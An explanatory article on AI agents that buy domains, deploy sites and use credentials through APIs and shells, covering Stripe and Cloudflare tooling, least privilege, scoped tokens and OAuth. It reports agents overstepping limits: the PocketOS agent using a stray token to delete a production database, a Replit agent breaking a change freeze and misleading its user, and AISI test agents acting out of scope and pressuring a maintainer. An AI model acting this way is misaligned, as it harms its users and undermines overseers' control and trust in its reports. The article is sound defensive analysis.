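# AI agents that operate payment, DNS and file systems through APIs and command-line tools

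## What separates an agent that acts from an assistant that answers

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model picks an action, a program carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the task ends. On its own, a language model only takes in text and produces more text. The program around it turns some of that text into an edited file, a running command or a request to a web service. These agents delete files, register domain names, change the records that direct web traffic and spend money, using access that belongs to the person or company they work for.

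Coding tools came first. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of the damage agents do to users' files, reports that products such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor have reached millions of users. Getting software to customers also involves opening accounts, copying passwords between dashboards, buying a domain name and entering a card number, and the companies that provide these services have started to let agents do these tasks. At Stripe, a payments company, agents make 70% of the requests for API resources that arrive through its command-line tool, according to Banna in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*. Banna leads one of the products that benefit from this traffic, and the figure counts requests whether or not they did what the user wanted.

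### How the loop runs

Suppose a user opens an agent in a folder of photographs and asks it to rename them by date. The harness, which is the program around the model, sends the model this prompt along with descriptions of the available tools, which let it read a file, list a folder or run a command. The model replies with a tool call, a piece of structured text that names one tool and gives its inputs. Producing this text does not change the photographs. The harness parses the call and either carries it out, refuses it, or asks the user to approve it. It then adds the result, such as a list of file names or an error message, to the conversation, and the model produces its next output from the updated conversation. The loop repeats until the model replies in plain text without a tool call. A session can run to hundreds of these turns, as Zhong and colleagues note.

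The harness, rather than the model, reads and changes files, so it is the natural place to stop a bad action. The model knows the results of its actions only from the text that comes back. If a command deletes more than it should and prints nothing, the model continues as though the command had worked. In one case that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent reported "No problems occurred" just after it had erased a file.

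### Shells, APIs and credentials

Harnesses usually give the model some built-in tools for common jobs such as reading and searching files, plus one tool that runs any shell command. The shell, or command line, is a text interface that starts programs with the user's own rights on the machine. The operating system applies the same rules to a command whether a person or a model wrote it, so `rm notes.txt` deletes the file either way. A built-in tool can only do what the harness's developers wrote, but the shell tool can start any program on the machine, so the model can do nearly anything the user could do there.

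Similarly, an API is an interface through which one program requests actions from a service. Cloudflare is a company that hosts websites and sells domains, and its reference page *Registrations* describes how to buy a domain name by API. The request has one required field, the name to buy, and carries a credential in its header, here an API token. A credential is a secret string that a service accepts as proof that the caller may act, and its scope is the set of actions and resources it permits. The service checks the string, and the outcome is the same whether it came from the account owner or from a program that found it in a file.

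Every API has its own conventions, so a harness would need custom code for each service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, removes most of that work. An MCP server is a program that offers a service's functions to agents in the standard format. Stripe runs one that lets any compatible agent use its API and search its documentation. Cloudflare's *Register domains wherever you build* (2026) explains that the company's MCP server covers its whole API, so agents could buy domains as soon as Cloudflare added a purchase function to the API in April 2026.

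Companies that run software commonly keep a test copy of the system, called staging, and a live one that customers depend on, called production. A developer who wipes the staging database loses an afternoon, but the same commands often work on production, and the only difference may be one web address or one credential.

Few of the tools these agents use are new. Registrars, which sell domain names, have offered APIs for years, but firms such as Namecheap and DNSimple designed theirs for resellers and developers (webhosting.today, 2026). An agent using the same API may choose which name to buy, whereas a developer's script buys the name the developer wrote into it.

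### From a prompt to a live website

On 30 April 2026, Cloudflare and Stripe launched a way for an agent to buy a domain and put a website on it. Cloudflare (2026) describes a run that starts without a Cloudflare account and ends with a working site. The agent uses Stripe Projects, which sets up services from many companies through the command line.

A person starts by installing Stripe's command-line tool and the Projects add-on, signing in to Stripe, and running `stripe projects init` in a folder. According to Stripe's documentation, this command creates the project's bookkeeping files and a text file of notes for any agent that works there. The person then asks the agent to build something and deploy it to a new domain.

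To find out what it can buy, the agent runs `stripe projects catalog`, which lists the services that participating companies ("providers") sell. Stripe refreshes the list by querying each provider every ten minutes, according to *Stripe* (Mestci, 2026), a write-up of a talk by Banna. The agent chooses a service based on the user's request, and the user does not need to know what is on the list. To get a domain, the agent requests `cloudflare/registrar:domain` with `stripe projects add`.

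Buying the domain requires a Cloudflare account, which the user may not have. A person would ordinarily fill in a signup form, but here the user has already signed in, and Stripe confirms the user's identity to Cloudflare. If no account exists for that email address, Cloudflare creates one immediately. If one already exists, the user grants access through OAuth, a standard procedure that lets account owners give a program access without sharing their password. In both cases the account belongs to the user, not to Stripe.

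Cloudflare then returns an API token to Stripe's tool. According to Stripe, the tool stores such credentials on the user's machine in an encrypted vault file and in a plain-text file, `.env`, that only the user's login can read. An agent running under that login can also read `.env`. In its notes for agents, Stripe asks them to list the available credentials with a command instead of opening the file, which works as long as the model follows the request. With the token, the agent can make requests to Cloudflare in the user's name.

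Payment works similarly. The user enters a card once, and Stripe gives each provider a separate payment token to charge, so the agent never receives the card number. Stripe also sets a default limit of $100 a month on what the agent can spend with any one provider. Cloudflare presents this limit as its answer to the worry that an agent might buy dozens of domains, and it is a fair answer for domains. Cloudflare resells them at cost, and in its example from April a .com name costs $8.57, so the default limit allows eleven a month.

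The limit applies to each provider separately. Stripe notes that with a $100 limit and three providers, the combined bill can reach $300. Prisma, a database company on the list, says that an upgrade fails before anything changes if it would cost more than the limit, and that usage charges count towards the same total.

Once it has the domain, the agent puts the site online by uploading the files, setting up the DNS records that direct browsers to the site's server, and installing the certificate that lets visitors connect securely.

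InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* (2026) lists four steps that still need a person's agreement: signing in to Stripe, accepting the terms of service, setting up billing, and deciding whether to merge code into the project's main copy. The last depends on how a team works, and the run that Cloudflare describes reaches a live site without it. Someone who already has a Cloudflare account must also give OAuth consent. Accepting the terms is a weaker check than it sounds, because Stripe's tool has an option, `--accept-tos`, that accepts a provider's terms with no prompt, and Stripe lists it among the options meant for scripts and agents. An agent can therefore accept the terms in a command it writes, though the user may be content with that.

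None of the four is an agreement to buy a particular domain. The user has agreed to have a payment method on file. The agent's developer decides whether anyone confirms the name and price. Cloudflare recommends a confirmation before each purchase and includes an instruction to seek permission in its documentation for agents, but it leaves the responsibility with the developer. InfoQ quotes a Hacker News commenter who watched the launch demonstration and noticed that the prompt asked for superseal.club but the agent bought superseal.cc. This is one viewer's remark about a video, so it is weak evidence of how often agents make such mistakes. The design does allow them, though, because an agent could buy the wrong name while passing every formal checkpoint and staying far below the spending limit.

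Stripe has since added separate sets of credentials for development, staging and production. Agents start in development, so that a stray one "won't access or impact" production, in Banna's words. That slightly overstates the protection, because the agent uses the same commands as the developer, and one of them, `stripe projects env use`, switches to another environment. The default is still useful because it makes an accident less likely, but it doesn't prevent one.

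### Four properties

A chat assistant given the same request, perhaps running on the same model, would reply with a shortlist of hosts, a few domain names and a page of instructions. That text might be better or worse than what the agent worked from. The two cases differ in four properties that the agent's run has and the assistant's reply lacks, rather than in skill.

An agent's actions have side effects, which are changes to files, services or money outside the conversation. The Cloudflare run produced a new account, a card charge and a registered domain, all of which remain after the user closes the window. A wrong answer from an assistant has no side effect until somebody acts on it.

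An agent also acts on someone else's authority. It has no payment card or legal identity of its own, so it makes purchases on the user's behalf and deletes things under the user's login. What it can do depends on the access the user has granted, regardless of what the task needs. The Paypers' *Stripe launches Treasury for AI agents* reports that businesses using Stripe's banking product for agents decide which accounts an agent can see, whether it can only read or also act, and when moving money needs a person's approval.

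Some of these actions cannot be undone. A completed domain registration is non-refundable. The command `stripe projects remove` deletes the service and its data at the provider, and Stripe warns that this cannot be reversed. The best figures on how often this matters come from Zhong and colleagues, who gathered 290 public reports of agents mishandling files, dated between February 2024 and March 2026. Among the reports of actual or demonstrated harm with a known outcome, 40% described a loss that was wholly (23%) or partly (17%) unrecoverable. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to fix. People seldom report a mistake that took ten seconds to fix, so the 40% surely overstates how often an agent's ordinary mistakes are permanent. The reports do show that permanent losses happen on real machines to people who had asked for something else.

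The last property is pace. An agent can take many actions before anyone looks at them, whereas in a chat the person controls the pace by deciding when to reply. Buying a domain through Cloudflare's API takes three calls and a few seconds, and Cloudflare says the purchase is complete by the time the user has read the response. A harness can slow the agent down with permission prompts, but users who see too many tend to stop reading them.

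The four properties separate agents from assistants but not from ordinary automation. A payroll script has all four, since it moves money, acts in the company's name, makes payments that are hard to reverse, and runs at two in the morning. The loop separates an agent from a script. Someone wrote the payroll script line by line and could in principle read it before it ran, and on the same input it would do the same thing next month. An agent chooses its steps during the run, based on a request in ordinary language and whatever it encounters along the way. Its actions can have the same consequences as a script's but are as unpredictable as a chatbot's replies, so people's usual habits of testing scripts and doubting chatbots don't quite cover it.

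### Cases near the line

Suppose a chatbot suggests a wrong command, the user pastes it into the shell, and a folder disappears. The loss can be as bad as anything an agent causes. By the four properties, it is still an assistant's error, because the chatbot changed nothing and the user ran the command under their own authority, with a chance to read it first. This classification is somewhat unsatisfying, since a user who pastes without reading contributes only the keystrokes. An agent whose harness requires approval for every command is also in nearly the same position as the chatbot, except that the user clicks instead of pasting. The difference between agents and assistants is therefore a matter of how many actions happen between one human check and the next.

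An assistant that only searches the web is harder to classify. It runs in the same loop as an agent, making tool calls, receiving results and deciding what to look up next. By that test alone it is an agent, but it fails most of the others. Searching leaves the world about as it was and usually needs none of the user's credentials, and a mistake produces a wrong answer, which the user can check. However, a search query sends text to somebody else's server, and if that text includes a password or a client's name, the disclosure can't be undone. A tool that only reads can therefore be considered safe only if its requests can't carry private information.

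The founder of Kubrio, a company that helps children make films and games, has connected an agent to the company's Stripe bank account. Each morning it checks balances, cancelled subscriptions, failed payments and refunds, and sends him a report. It has his authority to look at the company's money but doesn't move any. The Paypers reports that he plans to let it transfer funds and pay contractors, with his approval for each payment. The agent and its connection to the bank would stay the same, but the new permission would change the kinds of mistake it could make.

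An agent that prepares a change and leaves it for a person to apply is an assistant with respect to that change, since the outside world stays the same until the person approves it. Claude Duet, an application from the AI company Anthropic, shops this way. The Paypers' *Anthropic adds Stripe Link and MCP to Claude Duet* describes how the agent finds the item and the business owner approves each purchase before it goes through. This protection depends on how well the person reviews the draft, and an item and a price are much easier to review than a change to four thousand lines of code. A coding agent may also have run dozens of commands while preparing its draft, and each of those commands was already an action.

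Finally, an agent can operate a website through a browser instead of using the API, reading the page and clicking the buttons. It handles no API token, and its requests look like a customer's. All four properties still hold. The order is just as real, and the agent's authority comes from the user's signed-in session. This can be more dangerous than using the API, because a developer can limit a token to one kind of action, whereas a signed-in session generally allows everything the user may do on the site. The agent can also click straight through a confirmation page that would make a person pause.

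Companies are building for both routes. According to The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol*, Meta and Sierra, which makes customer-service agents, are working on a standard that lets a business decide whether agents come in by web page, by API or through the business's own agent. Under the standard, the customer separately decides whether the agent may only read or also write. This division seems right, because the route has little effect on how much harm an agent can do. The routes are also beginning to merge. *How Stripe is designing Checkout for AI agents* (Mecozzi and Kaliski, 2026) describes how Stripe uses WebMCP, which lets a web page offer its functions directly to an agent, to speed up purchases in the browser. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* documents a separate standard for agents' purchases.

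### The arithmetic of long tasks

A popular calculation suggests that agents are unlikely to finish long tasks without a mistake. It assumes that an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, so it gets n steps in a row right with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 99.5% of the time would make no mistakes in about 90% of 20-step runs, but in only about 37% of 200-step runs (0.995²⁰⁰). To complete 200 steps without a mistake in 95% of runs, it would need an error rate of about one in 3,900 steps.

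The multiplication is correct if errors are independent, but in agents' runs they are not. An agent that has misread the request will make one wrong move after another, while an agent that has understood it may make none. Suppose that each run has 200 steps, and that nine runs in ten contain no errors and the tenth contains ten. On average, 99.5% of steps are still correct, but now 90% of runs are free of errors. The same average could also mean that every run contains exactly one error, or that one run in 200 is wrong at every step and the rest are perfect. One can therefore infer almost nothing about the success rate of whole tasks from a per-step success rate without also knowing how the errors cluster. For the same per-step rate, more clustering means fewer bad runs, but those runs are much worse.

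The calculation also treats every error as final, but agents correct many of their errors because they see the results of their actions. When a test fails or an error message comes back, the agent can repair the damage with its next call. If an agent repairs four errors in five, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from 0.5% to 0.1% a step, and about 82% of 200-step runs end with no uncorrected errors, even with independent steps.

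An agent can correct only the mistakes it notices. Zhong and colleagues tested this with an experimental filesystem that shows the agent what each command did to the user's files and lets it undo the changes. They set 11 tasks in which a command did hidden damage, and the agents found and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the agents took the changes to be part of the job. Among their public reports where the agent's reaction was known, 68% described the agent carrying on as if nothing had happened. The two figures are compatible because people have no reason to report a mistake that the agent repaired itself, and because the agents in the experiment had help that ordinary ones lack. Eleven tasks is also a very small test. Most likely, agents are fairly good at fixing damage they can see, but on an ordinary machine they often can't see it.

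Going back was possible in that experiment because the filesystem held every change until the user accepted it, but many steps can't be held like this. Suppose, as an illustration, that 5 of the 200 steps are irreversible, say a purchase, two deletions and two emails, and that each still goes wrong 0.5% of the time. The chance that at least one of the five goes wrong is about 2.5%, or one run in forty. If the agent went from repairing four errors in five to repairing ninety-nine in a hundred, the other 195 steps would become almost perfectly safe, but the 2.5% risk would stay the same. Only checks made before an irreversible step can reduce that risk. A careful agent might, for example, slow down before a purchase, which would lower the error rate at that step.

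Retrying can add to the damage. InfoQ relays a scenario from the developer Patrick Hughes in which an agent keeps retrying a faulty call to a metered service. Each attempt triggers a charge, and by morning a $5 task has cost $400. Cloudflare's domain purchase is safe from this loop because nobody can register the same name twice. But if an agent buys superseal.cc and then notices that the user wanted superseal.club, it can correct the mistake only by buying a second domain.

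## What a credential lets an agent do

A wrong step by an agent does damage only if a machine or service carries it out. An online service accepts or rejects a request based on the credential sent with it, and nothing in the request shows what the user wanted. What the agent is able to do, what its credential permits, and what the user meant it to do can therefore differ, even though they seem like the same thing in everyday use.

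Suppose a user asks an agent with a shell to fix a broken login page. The agent can send any message to any address the machine can reach, but the service refuses messages that the agent's credential doesn't permit. The user intended perhaps a dozen of the messages the agent could send. The dangerous actions are those the service will accept but the user never intended. A less serious problem occurs when the service refuses an action the user wants.

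P is often larger than people assume because it covers every credential the agent can reach, including ones that nobody gave it for the job. If a company issues its agent a restricted token but leaves a powerful one in an old configuration file on the same machine, the restriction does not reduce P.

The usual advice is to grant each program only the rights its task needs, which is called the principle of least privilege. In the terms above, this means shrinking P until it is as close to I as possible.

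Least privilege only partly helps with a related problem, the confused deputy, in which someone gets a program to misuse a permission it legitimately holds. In the standard example, a compiler has permission to write to a computer centre's billing file. A user who lacks that permission tells the compiler to save its output under the file's name, and the compiler overwrites the bills. Every permission check passes because the compiler is allowed to write to the file. An agent is in the same position when it reads a hostile web page and uses its owner's token to follow the instructions there. Giving the agent fewer permissions limits the damage but doesn't resolve its confusion about whose instructions to follow.

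In the PocketOS case of April 2026, the agent had a token that let it do far more than anyone at the company realised, and nobody had tricked the agent.

### The PocketOS deletion

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's production database on Friday 24 April 2026. PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 running in Cursor, was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the disk space that holds a hosted database, at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems. It looked for a token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent Railway a single request. The request deleted the production database's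 volume and the backups attached to it. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

Crane had created the token only to add and remove custom domains (the web addresses attached to a site) from the command line. According to him, the page where he made it did not warn him that the token could also delete production data.

The newest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect their cars. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything. Railway had recovered data by 27 April. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's announcement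 and describes the recovery as apparently complete. The outlet had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine, and that it was the broadest kind Railway issues, with access to everything in the account. Customers who deleted a volume in Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. The API deletion also extended to the backups, which made them look unavailable. Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster.

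The missing delay had already affected another customer. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asks for help with a volume deleted on 13 April. An employee replies that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent, as the documentation warns, and that the 48-hour delay applies only to the dashboard. Yet Crane says that Railway's chief executive first responded to Crane's loss with "That 1000% shouldn't be possible."

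Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to the API, a change it announced on 1 May in *Changelog #0288* (2026). It also began delaying the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab also promises to revisit the token page so that customers can see how much access each token gives.

### How much of the story is established

Railway confirms the request, the token and the deletion, all of which it could see in its own systems. It could not see the staging task, the credential mismatch, the unrelated file or the purpose of the token, so Crane is the only source for those. When Abdelwahab writes that the agent was trying to fix something unrelated, he is presumably relying on Crane's post. In a PC Gamer article that the AI Incident Database reproduces as *Here we go again* (2026), Crane makes one admission against his own interest, telling a critic, "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer."

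The agent's own explanation is much weaker evidence. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had verified nothing and had broken every principle it was given. Crane calls this a written confession, and many headlines repeated it. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advised skepticism about the details because the chatbot had supplied some of them. In *Bad Vibes*, an angry response to Crane, Alvim (2026) compares the agent to a beetle walking across a keyboard and argues that neither can confess.

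Alvim overstates this a little. The model normally receives the conversation so far with each new question, so its list of what it did and failed to do could well be accurate, and anyone with the transcript could check it. But its answer to "why did you do that?" is not evidence of a motive, because it might produce the same plausible answer whether or not anything like a "guess" had occurred.

An earlier case shows how unreliable such statements can be. In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a coding platform, deleted a database belonging to a user named Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent later said it had panicked, and that it appeared to mislead Lemkin about whether he could recover the data.

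### Do prompts enforce anything?

Crane describes system prompts, the standing instructions that a harness sends to the model, as "advisory, not enforcing". He argues that limits on agents have to be built into the credentials and the API, because models sometimes act against their instructions and an API carries out any call that arrives with a valid credential.

PocketOS is a poor example of the first premise. The clearest rule the agent quoted forbids destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. A sensible employee would see the point of the rule and apply it more widely, as the agent did in its explanation afterwards, but the rule's wording did not cover the deletion. The agent also quoted an order never to guess, which is too vague to establish which calls are forbidden. The Replit case is better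 evidence, because Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and the agent made changes anyway. Since the premise is only that models sometimes disobey, a few clear cases are enough to support it.

Railway accepts the second premise almost as Crane states it. Abdelwahab describes the API's contract as "you authenticate, you call a mutation, the mutation runs", where a mutation is a request that changes something. More precisely, the API runs any call that the credential permits and rejects calls from credentials that lack the required permission. The argument still works with that correction.

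The conclusion is somewhat stronger than the premises support. They show that a limit must hold even when the model ignores its instructions, but such a limit doesn't have to be in the credential or the API. The harness, the program around the model, can also refuse to run a command. Crane notes that Cursor advertised guardrails of this kind, and that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in the enforcement of Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves. In that case the harness failed and the model also disobeyed its instructions. The advantage of a limit in the credential is that it applies to every caller, whether that is Cursor, another company's agent, a forgotten script or a thief.

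Many readers thought Crane was dodging responsibility. Alvim writes that he should be ashamed of blaming the software. A former programmer commenting on Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) asked how a development tool could have had any path to production. One reply in sungkhum's Railway forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, says that people who don't leave a production key in a random file should be fine. The thread also includes the remark "Scoped API keys would be nice though." Crane's critics have a point about blame, and he concedes part of it. But the forum reply about production keys does little to rebut his argument, because an exposed token is dangerous in proportion to what it permits. If this one had permitted only changes to custom domains, the worst result would have been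 a site that stopped answering at its usual address.

It is also hard to expect developers to store tokens carefully when the vendor's own advice encourages the opposite. Railway's current reference page, *Public API*, recommends the account token, Railway's broadest, for "Personal scripts, local development", which means using it on the same machine where a coding agent runs.

### Scoped keys, short-lived tokens and OAuth grants

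Crane and Railway disagree about whether narrower tokens existed. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it has unlimited rights. Abdelwahab replies for Railway that there were already four levels of access and that PocketOS happened to hold the widest. They are talking about different kinds of limits. A credential can be limited in where it works, such as one project, or in what it can do there, such as adding a domain. Railway's tokens can be limited only in where they work.

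According to the *Public API* page, an account token gives access to every resource and workspace its owner can use. A workspace token gives access to one workspace, a team's shared area, and a project token gives access to one environment within a project, such as staging. None of the three can be limited to certain operations.

About two years earlier, the user pascal had asked for a scoped token on Railway's forum after having trouble with a project token, and the reply suggested an account token instead. Crane is right that customers had long wanted better tokens, but the claim that tokens had no limits is wrong.

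Other companies divide rights by operation. Until 2024, according to DigitalOcean (2024), the cloud host's personal tokens could either read everything a team owned or read and change all of it. A script that only updated a firewall therefore needed a token that could change every server. The company then introduced custom scopes, which let a customer issue a token that can only create servers or only update firewalls. In January 2026, Cloudflare made a similar division in Access, its product for controlling who may sign in to a company's systems. A token can now end users' sessions without also being able to change the organisation's settings.

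OAuth adds a consent screen. Railway (2026) introduced OAuth in January, three months before the PocketOS deletion, mainly for other companies' applications. According to Railway's *Scopes & User Consent*, the application asks for a role and the user picks the projects or workspaces where it applies. The grant never exceeds the user's own role. If the user has approved the same application before, Railway may skip the consent screen, unless the developer sets an option that always shows it.

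The roles are viewer, member and admin, and each allows whatever a person in that role could do. They limit operations more than Railway's ordinary tokens do, because a viewer can't change much. They are still coarse, so an agent that needs to attach one domain has to request a role that also allows many other changes.

OAuth access tokens also expire. Railway's last an hour, after which the application uses a second secret, the refresh token, to obtain a new one. Expiry would probably have prevented the PocketOS deletion, because the agent found a token that somebody had created earlier for another job, and an hour-long token would most likely have expired by then. Expiry doesn't prevent mistakes made while a token is valid, and the deletion took only nine seconds. A refresh token left on disk also restores much of the risk, since whoever finds it may be able to keep obtaining new access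 tokens until the user revokes the grant.

How quickly a credential stops working after it is revoked depends on its type. An ordinary API token stops working as soon as the customer deletes it. When a user revokes an OAuth grant, the refresh token stops working immediately, but access tokens already issued can keep working for up to an hour, so an agent that has gone wrong could keep acting during that time.

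Railway's remote MCP server uses OAuth and leaves no token file on the user's machine. It offers a fixed set of tools, which rules out other calls through the server, but an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project. Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed set means an agent cannot "go rogue" there is therefore too strong. If the agent also has a shell, and a token remains on the disk, it can reach the API without the MCP server. For a coding agent that works in the user's terminal, Railway recommends its command-line tool, which stores a login session on the machine.

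### The least rights for some small jobs

The table compares the access a few ordinary jobs need with the narrowest credential available for each. A DNS zone is the set of DNS records for one domain.

| Job | Least rights it needs | Narrowest credential | What that permits beyond the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy one site on Railway | Upload a new version of one service and read its status | A project token, for one environment | Access to everything else in that environment, such as a database |
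| Attach a custom domain to that site | Add or remove addresses on one service | The same project token, or an OAuth grant as a project member | The same, or whatever a member may do in the project |
| Edit one DNS zone | Read, add, change and delete records in that zone | A token for DNS changes in that zone, where the DNS host offers one | Nothing, if the job is the whole zone |
| Change one record in a DNS zone | Read and change that record | The same zone token, unless the host can restrict it to a record | Changes to every other record, including those that direct the company's email |

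For deploying a site, a project token is much better than an account token. A token for staging would have kept the agent in staging. The row on custom domains is the relevant one for PocketOS, because Crane made the token for that job. He doesn't say which environment the domains belonged to, but customers' web addresses normally lead to production. If these did, even the narrowest token that could do the job would have reached the environment containing the production database. That would make Abdelwahab's statement that "The right scope existed" doubtful. A narrower token would have protected the company's other projects, but perhaps not the volume the agent deleted.

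Splitting the work into separate projects can make up for some of this. A token for the site's project can't touch a database in another project. The company then has to manage both projects and the connection between them, and somebody has to think of the split before the token is created. A DNS zone often can't be split this way, because the website's records and the email records belong to the same domain.

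### When narrow credentials get in the way

A credential that permits too little stops legitimate work, as two threads on Railway's forum show. In *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, jjao could not run a command with a workspace token. A reply said the resources needed an account token, and using one solved the problem. In the other thread, brezzy1337 got "Not Authorized" when trying to delete a service. A Railway employee explained that the token came from OAuth and lacked the admin role that deletion requires, and that personal API tokens skip that check. For both customers, the quickest fix was a more powerful credential, and a busy developer will usually choose it.

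Two forum threads show that restricted tokens do interrupt work, but not how often. A company that restricts every token will face small interruptions every week, whereas it may never have a disaster like the one at PocketOS. But a refusal is easy to notice and fix, which may not be true of a deletion. It seems reasonable to accept many interruptions to avoid one deleted production database, but less so for a hobby project with no data worth protecting.

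Agents complicate this trade-off because they may respond to a "Not Authorized" error by trying something else, whereas a person can ask a colleague what to do. According to Crane, the trouble at PocketOS began when a credential did not work. A narrow token can therefore make things worse if the agent can find a broader one, because the refusal gives it a reason to look. Restricting the agent's own token is useful only if someone also removes the other tokens it could find.

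### Exceeding scope without a stray token

Crane would rely on credentials because models are unreliable. Models are improving, however. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, describes alignment (how far a model's behaviour matches what people intend) as the company's main defence against misbehaviour. It reports that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI ran these tests itself. Even if the rate halves, a user who gives the agent twice as much work could still see about as many incidents as before.

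The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models in July 2026, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorised, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

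Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounts for 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in a single run. At least one such action occurred in 9 of the 43 Mythos runs (about 21%), 1 of the 35 Sol runs and none of the 44 runs with other models. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and some later agents found and reused what earlier ones had left behind. The runs were therefore not independent, and 21% is not a reliable estimate of Mythos's rate of misbehaviour.

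The conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In some runs, a faulty prompt misled the agent into thinking the challenge couldn't be solved within the intended limits. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because AISI hadn't thought it necessary. AISI also can't say to what extent the agents believed the situation was real.

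Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such episodes "genie behavior", a term that fits agents that pursue the goal they were given by means nobody would have approved. AISI had left I, as defined earlier, largely unstated. Stating the scope better might have prevented some of this behavior, but later tests suggest it would not have prevented all of it.

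AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in a fully simulated setting. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unsanctioned attack on the simulated supply chain that delivers software to users in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 did so in none of a smaller set of tests. In some runs, Astra continued after being told explicitly that everything not listed was out of bounds. Sometimes it acknowledged in its written reasoning that an action was out of scope and took it anyway. These results support Crane's first premise far better than the rule about git commands does.

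OpenAI's figures and AISI's can both be correct, because OpenAI's come from everyday coding tasks and AISI's from security exercises with OpenAI's usual safeguards off. AISI also counted *completed* attacks, so part of the increase may reflect a more skilful model rather than a less obedient one. The model may also have recognised that it was in a simulation. Skill still matters when deciding how much access to give an agent, because an unsanctioned action that succeeds does more damage than one that fails.

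Progress from one model to the next isn't guaranteed either. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, or for telling users accurately what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* gives a likely part of the reason. The model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early, and Jain said it was hard to balance pushing through obstacles against staying within limits. An agent that has learned to keep going can mistake a deliberate refusal for the same kind of obstacle as an expired token.

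The agents in the AISI incident of July had an open connection to the internet, and no stray token was involved. Anyone can create an account online, and a company can't prevent that by restricting its own credentials. AISI is now adding finer controls on which addresses its test systems can reach. OpenAI paused training that autumn, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that it resumed training its most capable models only after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the same month, describes sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring alongside alignment.

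## Deleted and overwritten files, databases and servers

PocketOS lost its database through one request to a hosting company. Most losses that users report are smaller and happen on their own machines. An agent with shell access needs no token to delete a file there, because its commands run with the user's permissions.

An action is destructive if it removes or replaces something existing, such as a file, a database or a running server. Overwriting counts as much as deletion, because an agent that fills a source file with placeholder text destroys its contents even though the file remains.

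A destructive action is reversible if somebody can restore the earlier state from what still exists, using no more time and money than they are willing to spend. Whether a command is reversible can depend on the folder it runs in, so the text of the command alone doesn't show whether it can be undone. If a programmer has committed a file to git, meaning that git has stored that version, one command restores it after `rm` deletes the file. If git has no copy, only a backup will help, because `rm` bypasses the trash folder.

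### Wrong goal, wrong scope and wrong use of a tool

Zhong and colleagues divide agents' wrong actions into three kinds. In the first, the agent has the wrong goal and does something the user didn't ask for. Claude Code deleted years of teaching materials after a user asked it to reorganise a folder and archive any files that didn't fit elsewhere. In the second, the agent takes the right kind of action but applies it too widely. One agent had permission to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all the project's code. In the third, the agent understands the request and picks the right target, but writes a command that does something else.

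The best-known example of this last error involves a file named `~`. Before starting a program, the shell replaces a `~` at the beginning of a word with the path of the user's home directory, the folder that holds their documents, photographs and settings. If an agent runs `rm -rf ~` to delete a stray file called `~`, the program `rm` receives a path such as `/Users/ana` instead. The `-r` option tells `rm` to delete everything inside the folder, and `-f` stops it from asking for confirmation. Zhong and colleagues cite a report in which Claude Code deleted a user's home directory this way.

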